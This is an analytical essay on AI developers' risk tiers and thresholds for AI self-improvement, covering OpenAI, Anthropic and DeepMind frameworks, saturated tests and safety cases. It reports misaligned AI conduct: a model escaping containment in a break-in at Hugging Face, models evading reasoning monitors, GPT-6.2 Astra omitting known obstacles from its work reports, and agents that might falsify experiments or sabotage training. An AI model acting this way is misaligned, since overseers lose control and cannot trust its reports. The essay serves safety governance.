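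Continued acceleration is still a projection. On the average estimate that Chan and colleagues used, once AI did all the research, the first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. A fourfold margin, or two doublings, would last 7.9 months the first time, 4.6 months the second and 2.6 months the third. A review interval that was short enough for one margin could therefore be too long for the next, even if the rules stayed the same. No developer has automated all its research, and Clymer and colleagues call their own accounts of rapid self-improvement speculative.

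### Dangerous abilities that rise together

Most risk categories cover one area of ability. A model that gets better at planning biology experiments doesn't automatically get better at breaking into networks. Self-improvement is different because it produces better models, which may be more dangerous in several areas at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that one reason to watch AI self-improvement is that it could make other risks emerge faster. Anthropic writes that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats in its policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI, develop very quickly. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it could identify and deal with them through oversight. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses acceleration under "cross-cutting content", separately from its chapters on particular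 threats.

Separate ratings therefore become correlated. Suppose a developer tracks three dangerous abilities, each with a 10% chance of crossing a threshold before the next review. In the first version, the three are independent. In the second, there is a 10% chance that research suddenly accelerates. Each ability has a 70% chance of crossing if it does and about a 3.3% chance if it doesn't.

| Chance before the next review | Unrelated abilities | Abilities linked by acceleration |
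|---|---|---|
| A particular ability crosses | 10% | 10% |
| At least one crosses | 27% | 18% |
| All three cross | 0.1% | 3.4% |

Each rating, read on its own, is 10% in both versions. But the link makes a triple crossing about 34 times as likely, and it also makes it more likely that there are no crossings. A developer that planned for one emergency at a time could go through several reviews with no crossings, then need stronger security, new misuse filters and better monitoring of its own agents in the same month. Many of the same people would probably have to do all of that work.

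Ratings can also depend on each other through shared safeguards. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around the isolation and monitoring that constrain it, which could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". A high rating for hacking would then be a reason to doubt low ratings for other risks, even if the model's other abilities hadn't changed.

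So far, though, the abilities have not all risen together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on hacking and biological design. On a new test of breaking through the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and Astra against 10. On a test of predicting how well altered virus shells assemble, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, both below OpenAI's warning level of 0.6. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement.

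This supports keeping separate categories, since a single grade for the whole model would have hidden the difference. A low self-improvement rating also doesn't mean that other risks are low, because Astra reached the top cybersecurity tier without a High rating in self-improvement. Not all of the biology results were flat. When the research organisation SecureBio asked the models to reproduce biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance on average and Sol 69%. That task is largely programming, so the link may be strongest among abilities that consist mostly of computer work, and weaker where progress depends on laboratories. A simultaneous rise in every dangerous ability is still a projection.

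### Tests that stop working

To place a model in a tier, assessors need tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for nearly all models. Once models get almost everything right, a test is saturated and can't distinguish a model just over the tier's threshold from one far beyond it. The Astra card describes several tests that OpenAI retired or replaced, for this and other reasons, and a new one that was nearly saturated when it first appeared.

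| Area | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to assess the High level | Both saturated, and OpenAI retired them |
| Cybersecurity | SRE-Bench, a new test of working out how software functions without its source code | Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when allowed four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol |
| Self-improvement | Monorepo-Bench | Approached saturation, and OpenAI replaced it |
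| Self-improvement | OPQA | Included problems that no model could solve under the test conditions, and OpenAI replaced it |
| Biology | Predicting which proteins bind | A label in the test software gave away that each problem had one right answer, and OpenAI retired it |
| Biology | Designing DNA sequences | Other AI models' predictions determined the scores, without laboratory checks, and OpenAI retired it |

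Saturation weakens low ratings more than high ones. A perfect score on a hard test is still good evidence that a model belongs in at least the corresponding tier. But to show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a test the model fails. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's assessment of automated research. The company kept its risk rating at "low" but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated.

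Without good tests, developers have to rely more on judgement. They can ask their own researchers how much AI helps, but people are not very good at estimating this. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's review of Anthropic's February report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from similar surveys.

Faster progress also shortens the useful life of each new test. Suppose a test is informative while models' effective scale grows 20-fold, from the first few successes to near-perfect scores. That takes about 16 months if effective scale grows 9-fold a year, and 8 months if it grows 81-fold. If designing the test takes six months, during which models keep improving, the developer gets about ten months of use in the first case and two in the second. Replacing a test also breaks the series of scores, which makes it harder to estimate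 g, the number the review interval depends on.

Safety training can distort scores too. Astra scored 63% on one set of 60 biology questions, but would have scored 90% if its refusals had counted as correct. OpenAI's warning level was 80%. The company cautiously relied on the higher figure, but that figure doesn't show how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

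AI systems now do some of the safety analysis. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor when it tested how easily a monitor could detect what Astra was doing from its written reasoning. In August, OpenAI said it expected models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. Anthropic thinks AI that can automate AI research might also be doing much of the research behind risk assessments. In that case, it recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

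There is a good case for using AI to assess safety evidence, because people may be unable to read it all in time without help. OpenAI also points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. But the checks may not be independent. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault one time in a hundred. That could rise to nearly one time in ten if the second reviewer is a model with the same blind spots as the first. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

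### From misuse to loss of control

Many capability thresholds describe how a model could help a dangerous person, such as a novice who wants to make a weapon or a criminal who wants to break into a bank. But the same ability can be dangerous even when no such person is involved. OpenAI considered both possibilities for Astra's hacking skills.

Both cases are rated Critical, but refusals and account bans do little about an agent that no malicious user is directing. A developer that looked only at the rating and strengthened its model's refusals could leave the danger from the model itself almost unchanged.

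A model's risk can change while its capability tier stays the same, and self-improvement makes this more likely because companies give AI more of the work of building AI. For example, a company might let a model answer programming questions in January, with a person reading each suggestion before using it. In August it might let the same model prepare training data, run experiments and check the results, so that a mistake or a deliberate change could get into the next model before anyone noticed. The model would still be in the same capability tier because its scores hadn't changed.

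Clymer and colleagues separate the risks of automating AI research from the risks of rapid improvement. An agent doing automated research might put dangerous material into training data, falsify a safety experiment, fail to report harmful behaviour by another model, or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. None of these requires fast progress. If a company automated most of its research but lacked the computing power to speed it up, the source of risk could still shift from its users to its agents.

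OpenAI has measured part of this change. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue, so these figures are evidence of wider delegation, not lost control. The break-in at Hugging Face came closer to lost control, since nobody directed the individual steps and OpenAI had not rated the escaped model Critical. An agent that people could never bring back under control remains a projection.

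The change in the type of risk doesn't necessarily raise the total. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A more capable model that also behaves better might be safer to rely on, though OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. A tier based only on capability can't reflect the better behaviour or the difficulty of monitoring.

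Some graded schemes account for this. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI that depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. It says the threat is most relevant in the near term to models used extensively inside AI companies, which may have opportunities to influence their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". An assessor can therefore record a change in the type of danger if the scheme already has a category for the new type, but a danger that nobody has listed would still have no rating.

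### When a level no longer marks the same danger

The third failure can happen even if assessors measure a model's abilities perfectly and know exactly how people use it. For example, if hospitals used a model to repair their software, that model would be less dangerous a year later.

Assessors could then disagree about the model's tier, because OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "hardened" targets. If "hardened" means well defended by the standards of 2025, when OpenAI wrote the threshold, the model keeps its rating even though it is less dangerous. If it means well defended by the standards at the time of assessment, the model could drop a tier. The first reading makes the tier a stable measure of ability, while the second keeps it closer to the actual danger.

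The danger can also rise within a tier. Irregular, the security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. If models kept the same abilities but cost a third as much to run, an attacker with a fixed budget could make three times as many attempts, yet the models would cross no new capability threshold.

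Baselines can also make risk tiers unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a new model's risk with baselines that include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each comparison looks acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. If each new model adds 20% to the risk from the one before, the risk grows about sixfold after ten models. That takes two and a half years with a new model every three months, and ten months with a new model every month.

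European transport regulators use a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This works well when the existing railways are safe and change slowly. But when an AI developer compares its model with a competitor's latest release, that release may be more dangerous than the one used in the last comparison.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI, for example, assesses biological weapons risk against the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline is less useful for deciding whether to withhold a particular model. By 2030, a new model might give a novice far more help than the 2021 tools did while adding nothing to what a dozen free models already offered. The fixed baseline would correctly show that the total danger had grown, but not how much withholding the new model would reduce it.

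Developers can also discover that a threshold doesn't indicate the danger they thought it did. Anthropic originally planned stricter safeguards for models that showed certain abilities to copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it decided that those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its ASL-3 protections, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing. That revision came from better understanding rather than self-improvement, but faster progress would leave developers less time to learn from such mistakes before models reached the next threshold.

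Self-improvement could also make a level more dangerous by shortening the warning time. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how long governments have after learning of a dangerous capability before it spreads to malicious or careless people. They call the resulting problem "adaptation lag" and think it arguably exists already. A hospital that has two years to replace its old equipment may be ready for attackers who have a High-level model, but with only four months it probably won't be, because faster AI research doesn't give it more technicians to do the work.

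AI could also help defenders. Astra completed every task of finding, analysing and repairing software flaws when OpenAI tested it under the looser restrictions intended for trusted defenders. However, a model writes a repair in minutes or hours, while an organisation can take months to install it everywhere. It is not yet known whether defence will speed up or fall behind overall, so the direction in which the meaning of the cybersecurity tiers will change is also uncertain.

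### Would faster assessment be enough?

Defenders of tiers can reply that faster progress doesn't change a tier defined by ability. If a tier is for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, it just means that models reach that tier sooner. On this view, the problem is slow assessment, and developers should keep their tiers and test more often.

Astra is good evidence for this reply. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating went from High to Critical in seven months, yet the company raised the possibility of a Critical rating almost four weeks before it released the model, using a threshold it had written 16 months earlier. The threshold was still useful, and the assessment came in time for the release decision.

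The reply is mostly right about ratings that go out of date. Even if effective scale grew 81-fold a year, reviews every three months would fit within a fourfold margin. The developer would need tests that still worked and enough people to do them properly, which Anthropic found hard at that pace. It would also need safeguards ready in time. Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In two years, effective scale grows 81-fold at the slower rate and 6,561-fold at the faster one, so preparation would have to begin while models were still very far from the threshold.

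A developer that started too late could still avoid the danger by stopping work until its safeguards were ready, as OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level. Fast assessment is therefore enough only if the developer is willing to stop. OpenAI paused part of its work in August, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Stopping is harder when competitors keep working. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

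Some risk ratings are wrong for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress or testing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without its bioweapon filters. It then revised its February assessment of bioweapon risk. Testing the models more often would not have found the problem, because the fault was in how the company applied its safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) had been sceptical of these periodic reports but changed his mind because they revealed so much that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose. This supports thorough reviews, which are the hardest to speed up.

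More frequent testing is a weaker answer when the type of risk changes. A daily test of hacking skills would have produced the same score throughout for the example model that answered questions in January and prepared training data in August. Assessors would have to examine what work the company gave the model, what it could access and who checked the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework. More frequent capability tests alone would not have met that need.

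Testing more often doesn't help when a capability level no longer marks the same danger, because it would only attach the same label sooner. It assumes that a fixed ability poses a fixed risk. A stable measure of ability would still let assessors compare models from different years, but they would have to reassess how much harm each level could do, using evidence about attackers' costs, the state of defences and what other models already offer. Much of that evidence comes from hospitals, banks and software companies, so how quickly it accumulates depends on them.

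## Where to set the threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These are harder to write than thresholds for hacking or weapons, because they concern a whole company's rate of progress, which also depends on its staff, money and chips. The companies have set their thresholds at different points, and Anthropic has changed its own several times since 2024.

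### The definitions compared

OpenAI sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as evidence either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months in which each generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

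Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has one threshold for automated research, and a model can cross it in two ways.

| | OpenAI's High | OpenAI's Critical | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Equivalent to an engineering assistant for every researcher | A superhuman research scientist | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
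| **Or speed** | No separate test | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Twice the pace, plausibly because of automation |
| **What the company does** | Applies High-standard security controls | Halts development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Pursues ambitious security research, logs all critical AI development, assesses alignment, and publishes Risk Reports with outside review |

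A model could pass one of the two ability tests and fail the other. A model with brilliant research ideas that couldn't keep a large training run going might count as a superhuman scientist, but it couldn't replace Anthropic's engineers. A model that did every research job at an ordinary professional standard could replace the whole staff without being superhuman at anything. That second model would fully automate AI research, which is what OpenAI means by Critical, yet it wouldn't satisfy OpenAI's first sign.

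The lower number in Anthropic's speed test doesn't make its policy stricter overall. OpenAI requires a halt at Critical. Anthropic recommends that any developer past Anthropic's threshold make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, but doesn't promise to meet that standard itself regardless of what other developers do. It commits to delaying its own work only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

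OpenAI requires less for self-improvement than for hacking at the High level. A model with High hacking ability also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a time to prepare. It expects to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

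Google DeepMind describes its concern in terms of consequences. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that its critical levels for machine-learning research focus on models that could accelerate AI development "to potentially destabilizing levels". Before DeepMind releases a model that has reached a relevant level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. For advanced research abilities, it has extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company. This is sensible because a model can speed up AI research without being released. In April 2026 DeepMind also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

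### Early and late signs

OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator, which changes before the thing it signals, and the fivefold pace a lagging one, which changes afterwards.

A halt based on the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, could be a false alarm, because the agent might never produce a fivefold speed-up if the company had too few chips to test its ideas. Months of fivefold progress would be much better evidence, but by then the company would have several new generations of models that its safety staff had barely had time to study.

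Anthropic's tests lean towards early warning. The replacement test covers what models could do, whether or not Anthropic has let them do it, and a model can cross the threshold at up to five times the cost, before replacing anyone makes financial sense. The speed test also applies if Anthropic only expects progress to double. But the cost limit can obscure how close a model is to the threshold. Suppose a model could replace the whole staff at 12 times the cost. If the cost then fell to a third, as Irregular estimated for successful hacking solutions between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the model would cross the threshold without gaining any new capability.

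### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that such systems could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered systems that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level covered systems that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective scale.

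On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed that level.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. By April, the policy had a single threshold for automated research and no entry-level one. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI now covers part of what the old level covered. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research, with less demanding safeguards.

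Version 3.0 described a dramatic acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either AI progress or researcher productivity. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities. In the earlier example, where effective research effort is the harmonic mean of thinking and computing, doubling the thinking with the same chips raises effective effort by only a third. A company could therefore double every researcher's output and still fall well short of Anthropic's threshold.

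### When AI helps a lot but progress stays level

The July revision addressed the case where AI does so much of the research that progress would be far slower without it, but the overall pace is constant or falling because discoveries are getting harder or money for new chips is running out. In April's version, Anthropic compared the actual pace only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It now also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace it observed before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models.

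The table shows the effect on four invented companies. A pace of 1 is the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much.

| Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Has AI doubled the pace? (April and July) | Is it twice the earlier record? (July only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | No | Yes |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | No | No |

The second company is hard to classify because AI has doubled its pace, but only back to the old record. Anthropic says it would not count this as crossing the threshold, since there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

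Anthropic's answer makes sense if the worry is speed, since society would have as much time to adapt as before. But the second company's position may be unstable. If a delayed data centre opened and raised the pace it could manage without AI from 0.5 to 1.0, its actual pace might jump from 1.0 to 2.0 with no change in its models. AI would also produce half of the company's progress, so a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere. Anthropic can deal with the risk of interference under its misalignment threshold, but a company that wanted warning of the jump would need to track AI's contribution even while its pace was steady.

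The answer also fits awkwardly with the replacement test, which doesn't mention speed. If AI could do every research job at an acceptable cost but progress didn't speed up, that test would still put the model over the threshold.

In April, it was enough that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration. Another, less conspicuous change in July was to require that this seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, but they don't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing it. On METR's later central estimates, the model would have been below the threshold under either version.

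### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

To apply a speed test, a company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which it can't observe. A developer that doubled its pace in a year probably also hired people, bought chips and raised money. A company could withhold AI from randomly chosen teams, but those teams would still benefit from other teams' discoveries, and few companies would want to slow down their own researchers.

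METR's October estimates show how much depends on the share of the speed-up attributed to AI. METR's central estimates put Anthropic in roughly the position of the last company in the table. If AI's share of the increase stayed at METR's tentative 80%, Anthropic's pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double what it would be without AI. If AI's share were 100%, 2.0 times the old pace would be enough. Both figures are within METR's 95% interval for the speed-up.

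These numbers are only a rough check, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, while Anthropic's test refers to aggregate capabilities. An assessor could also accept the same measurements but reach a different verdict just by changing their judgement about what caused the progress.

Anthropic allows for this uncertainty by asking only whether it is "plausible" that automation is responsible for much of the doubling. OpenAI also requires a causal link, since the model itself has to be "causing" the faster generations, but it doesn't explain how it would separate the model's effect from that of larger computers. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, whereas Anthropic's may become harder to use over time, because the last models that people built without much help from AI are getting older and newer researchers may never have worked without it.

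### What recent models were rated

OpenAI's ratings rose to High during 2026, and the first released model to get there arrived in November.

| Model | Date | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Below AI R&D-4, but hard to rule out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High |
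| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High |

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for hacking and for biology and chemistry. It introduced a new set of self-improvement tests for the GPT-5.6 launch and used them again for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What the model has to do | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days | Astra scored 78.05%, better than Sol but below OpenAI's indicative level for High |
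| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | OpenAI calls Astra's performance strong |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model on one chip | Astra beat Sol; the best human solution cuts the time by 72% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one chip | The score is the share of the gap to a professionally tuned version that the AI closes |
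| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 practical machine-learning problems | The score is a percentile among strong reference solutions |

OpenAI gives the debugging test particular weight because bugs waste computing and slow the testing of ideas. Six of the test's tasks measure whether a model can rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a faulty training environment, without a hint about what to look for. A score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of the 41 problems. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and if the 41 are a fair sample of such problems, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. A score close to the threshold therefore can't reliably show which side of it a model is on.

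None of these tests measures the High threshold directly. The threshold depends on how much more OpenAI's researchers achieve with the model than they did in 2024, while the tests measure success at separate tasks. OpenAI cautions that NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the frontier. A model could also do well on all five tests but help researchers little, for example if checking its work took as long as doing it.

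In August, OpenAI counted roughly three agent-workdays for every human one. That figure measures how long agents run, and a day of running isn't necessarily worth a day of a good engineer's time. If it meant three assistants for each researcher, it would go well beyond the High definition and conflict with the rating. This discrepancy is a reason to define a unit of useful work before relying on the comparison with an assistant.

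Eleven weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on the same day, has the same ratings for hacking and for biology and chemistry, so the two models differ only in self-improvement. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally at this level. An internal model may have reached that level earlier, which matters because most of the risk from automated research arises inside the company.

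Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with admitting that the model is High for self-improvement. He also reports that OpenAI went beyond the security controls required at that level by increasing its monitoring and checking the model's alignment, though he doubts these measures would be enough when it mattered most. Some of OpenAI's findings support his caution. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both traits are undesirable in a research assistant. For example, people may base their next experiment on a report that omits what went wrong.

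### Would OpenAI's threshold come too late?

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator triggered a halt. The post interprets "several months" as six, which at five times the 2024 pace gives 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. Rounding to three years is fair if the figure includes some progress made while the pace was still climbing to fivefold.

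The result depends heavily on how one interprets "several". Three months would mean 15 months of progress, and nine months would mean 45. In OpenAI's example of one generation every four weeks, six months would bring six or seven generations, each as big a step as the one from o1 to o3. The total could also be larger than the post suggests. If the pace rose from normal to fivefold over a year, by the same percentage each month, that year would add about 30 more months of progress.

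Six months' worth of this progress would have happened anyway at the 2024 pace. The post's calculation covers progress without a halt, but OpenAI would still have some safeguards in place. It requires security controls at High, and models with Critical hacking ability need safeguards during development whatever their self-improvement rating.

The requirement to sustain the pace is harder to defend. The averaged estimates that Chan and colleagues used imply that a company with fully automated research would go from twice its starting pace to five times in about 5.6 months, and from five times to ten in less than two more months. By the time the company had confirmed that it had kept up a fivefold pace for several months, it would probably be going much faster. OpenAI's leading indicator is supposed to catch such a company earlier, but the post argues that an agent better than the best human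 researchers would come too late as a warning, and that OpenAI gives no test for "superhuman".

The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation of improvement or explaining how to tell whether two releases are equally large steps. This problem is serious because a developer can make its generations appear to come faster by releasing smaller ones. OpenAI could reduce it by choosing one or more fixed sets of tests and stating how large a gain on them counts as a generation.

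The argument about measurement error is less convincing. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of progress in pre-training efficiency with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be too small to detect with such uncertainty. Suppose the interval is for the time efficiency takes to double, and that a company measured this doubling time in two periods, with independent errors of that size. The ratio between the two speeds would then be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 either way. That could hide a twofold acceleration but not a fivefold one, so the objection counts more against Anthropic's twofold test, which the post favors, than against OpenAI's. Progress in post-training is harder to measure, as the post says, so both tests could be less reliable than this calculation suggests.

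The post complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. The complaint still applies to GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI again reported outside tests of hacking but only its own five tests of self-improvement. Some of the evidence is confidential, but independent assessment is still possible, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show. Anthropic's policy has a related weakness. It guarantees outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic decides whether a model is past it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, has also been able to request a review.

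### A limit on task length

The post proposes replacing OpenAI's definition with a single number measured by METR, an independent body. Developers would halt when a model's time horizon passed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Two months is the post's rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The post describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and treats having a concrete commitment as more important.

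This would be a leading indicator that people outside the company could check without access to its internal records. The post estimates that developers would have roughly two years to prepare if time horizons double every 3.5 months. Two years allow nearly seven doublings, so reaching two months of full-time work (about 350 hours) in that time implies a starting point of about three hours. From 16 hours, time horizons would reach the limit in about 16 months.

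Comparing a model with people on two-month tasks would be expensive because people would have to do the tasks too. Fifty tasks, each attempted by one person, would take more than eight years of work in total, and the tasks might be out of date before the results were in. Testers could extrapolate from shorter tasks, but the decision to halt would then depend on a projection.

Task length may also be a poor guide to research ability. If Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark extrapolations and OpenAI's own data also applied to tasks that AI completes half the time, a two-month horizon on benchmarks would correspond to about 11 hours of real research work. A halt at that point might be premature. A halt could also come too late, because thousands of agents working on short tasks could greatly speed up a company's research even if none of them could finish a two-month project.

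The limit seems more useful as a trigger for an outside investigation than as an automatic stop. Investigators could examine what the number doesn't measure, including how much of the research AI is doing and whether people can still check it.

### The case for a high threshold

Halts are disruptive, and a low threshold makes mistaken ones more likely. Some of METR's estimates for Anthropic are below a twofold acceleration and others are above it. If OpenAI's rule for Critical models applied at twofold, whether a developer in Anthropic's position had to stop work might depend on which statistical method was used. A fivefold acceleration would be much harder to mistake for noise or for the effect of a larger computing budget.

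Twice the pace may also be manageable. A company could review its models twice as often or start preparing safeguards earlier, though Anthropic has found frequent assessments difficult. OpenAI reserves its Critical tier for acceleration that its current oversight couldn't keep up with. That point depends on the quality of the oversight, so neither a twofold nor a fivefold speedup is a natural boundary.

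Supporters of a high threshold can add that the world may not be safer if only some developers stop. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. More capable AI could help with that research. OpenAI's goals, according to *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, include building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. If OpenAI succeeds, it will have built something at or near its Critical level, and a threshold far below that level would stop the project before it could contribute much to safety.

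These are good reasons to require strong evidence before a long halt, but weaker reasons for having no threshold between an engineering assistant and a fully automated laboratory, or for waiting several months to confirm a fivefold acceleration. A developer could call in outside reviewers at a twofold acceleration, and suspend its largest training runs after the first unusually fast generation while it worked out the cause. If the acceleration came from new chips, the developer would have lost a few weeks.

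How much a halt would delay OpenAI also depends on work it can do beforehand. It has to stop only until it has "specified" safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard, which, according to the LessWrong post, it has never defined. If OpenAI wrote a demanding standard for self-improvement now and met it before a model reached Critical, the halt might be unnecessary. Waiting until then to write the standard would mean deciding which safeguards were sufficient while its largest project was on hold.

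## Methods that rely less on fixed tiers

A threshold sets when a developer has to act, but someone still has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Safety cases and Risk Reports focus on that judgement. Other methods estimate harm directly, give earlier warnings, or slow development to give assessors more time.

### Safety cases and strong arguments

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument about the safety of one system in a particular setting. A developer starts with a claim, such as "this research agent won't sabotage its successor's training", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the agent lacks the skill to tamper with the training code, and that a reviewer would notice any tampering before the training run began. An assessor then accepts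 or rejects the case, and the agent stays out of use if the case is rejected.

Because the argument is about a particular system, nobody has to guess years ahead which controls a future model will need. But the easy arguments stop working as models improve. Anthropic expects a case about sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. Later, the developer would probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. An argument that depends on more claims is also more likely to fail. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and an assessor is 90% sure of each, the assessor should be only 59% sure of the conclusion.

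Anthropic's "strong argument" standard works in much the same way. At its automated-research threshold, it recommends that a developer argue for three conclusions.

- No user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- The model doesn't significantly help malicious insiders to cause one, even those with the most access. This probably requires controls that bind the chief executive too.
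- The models have no dangerous goals from training, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason.

Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

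In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

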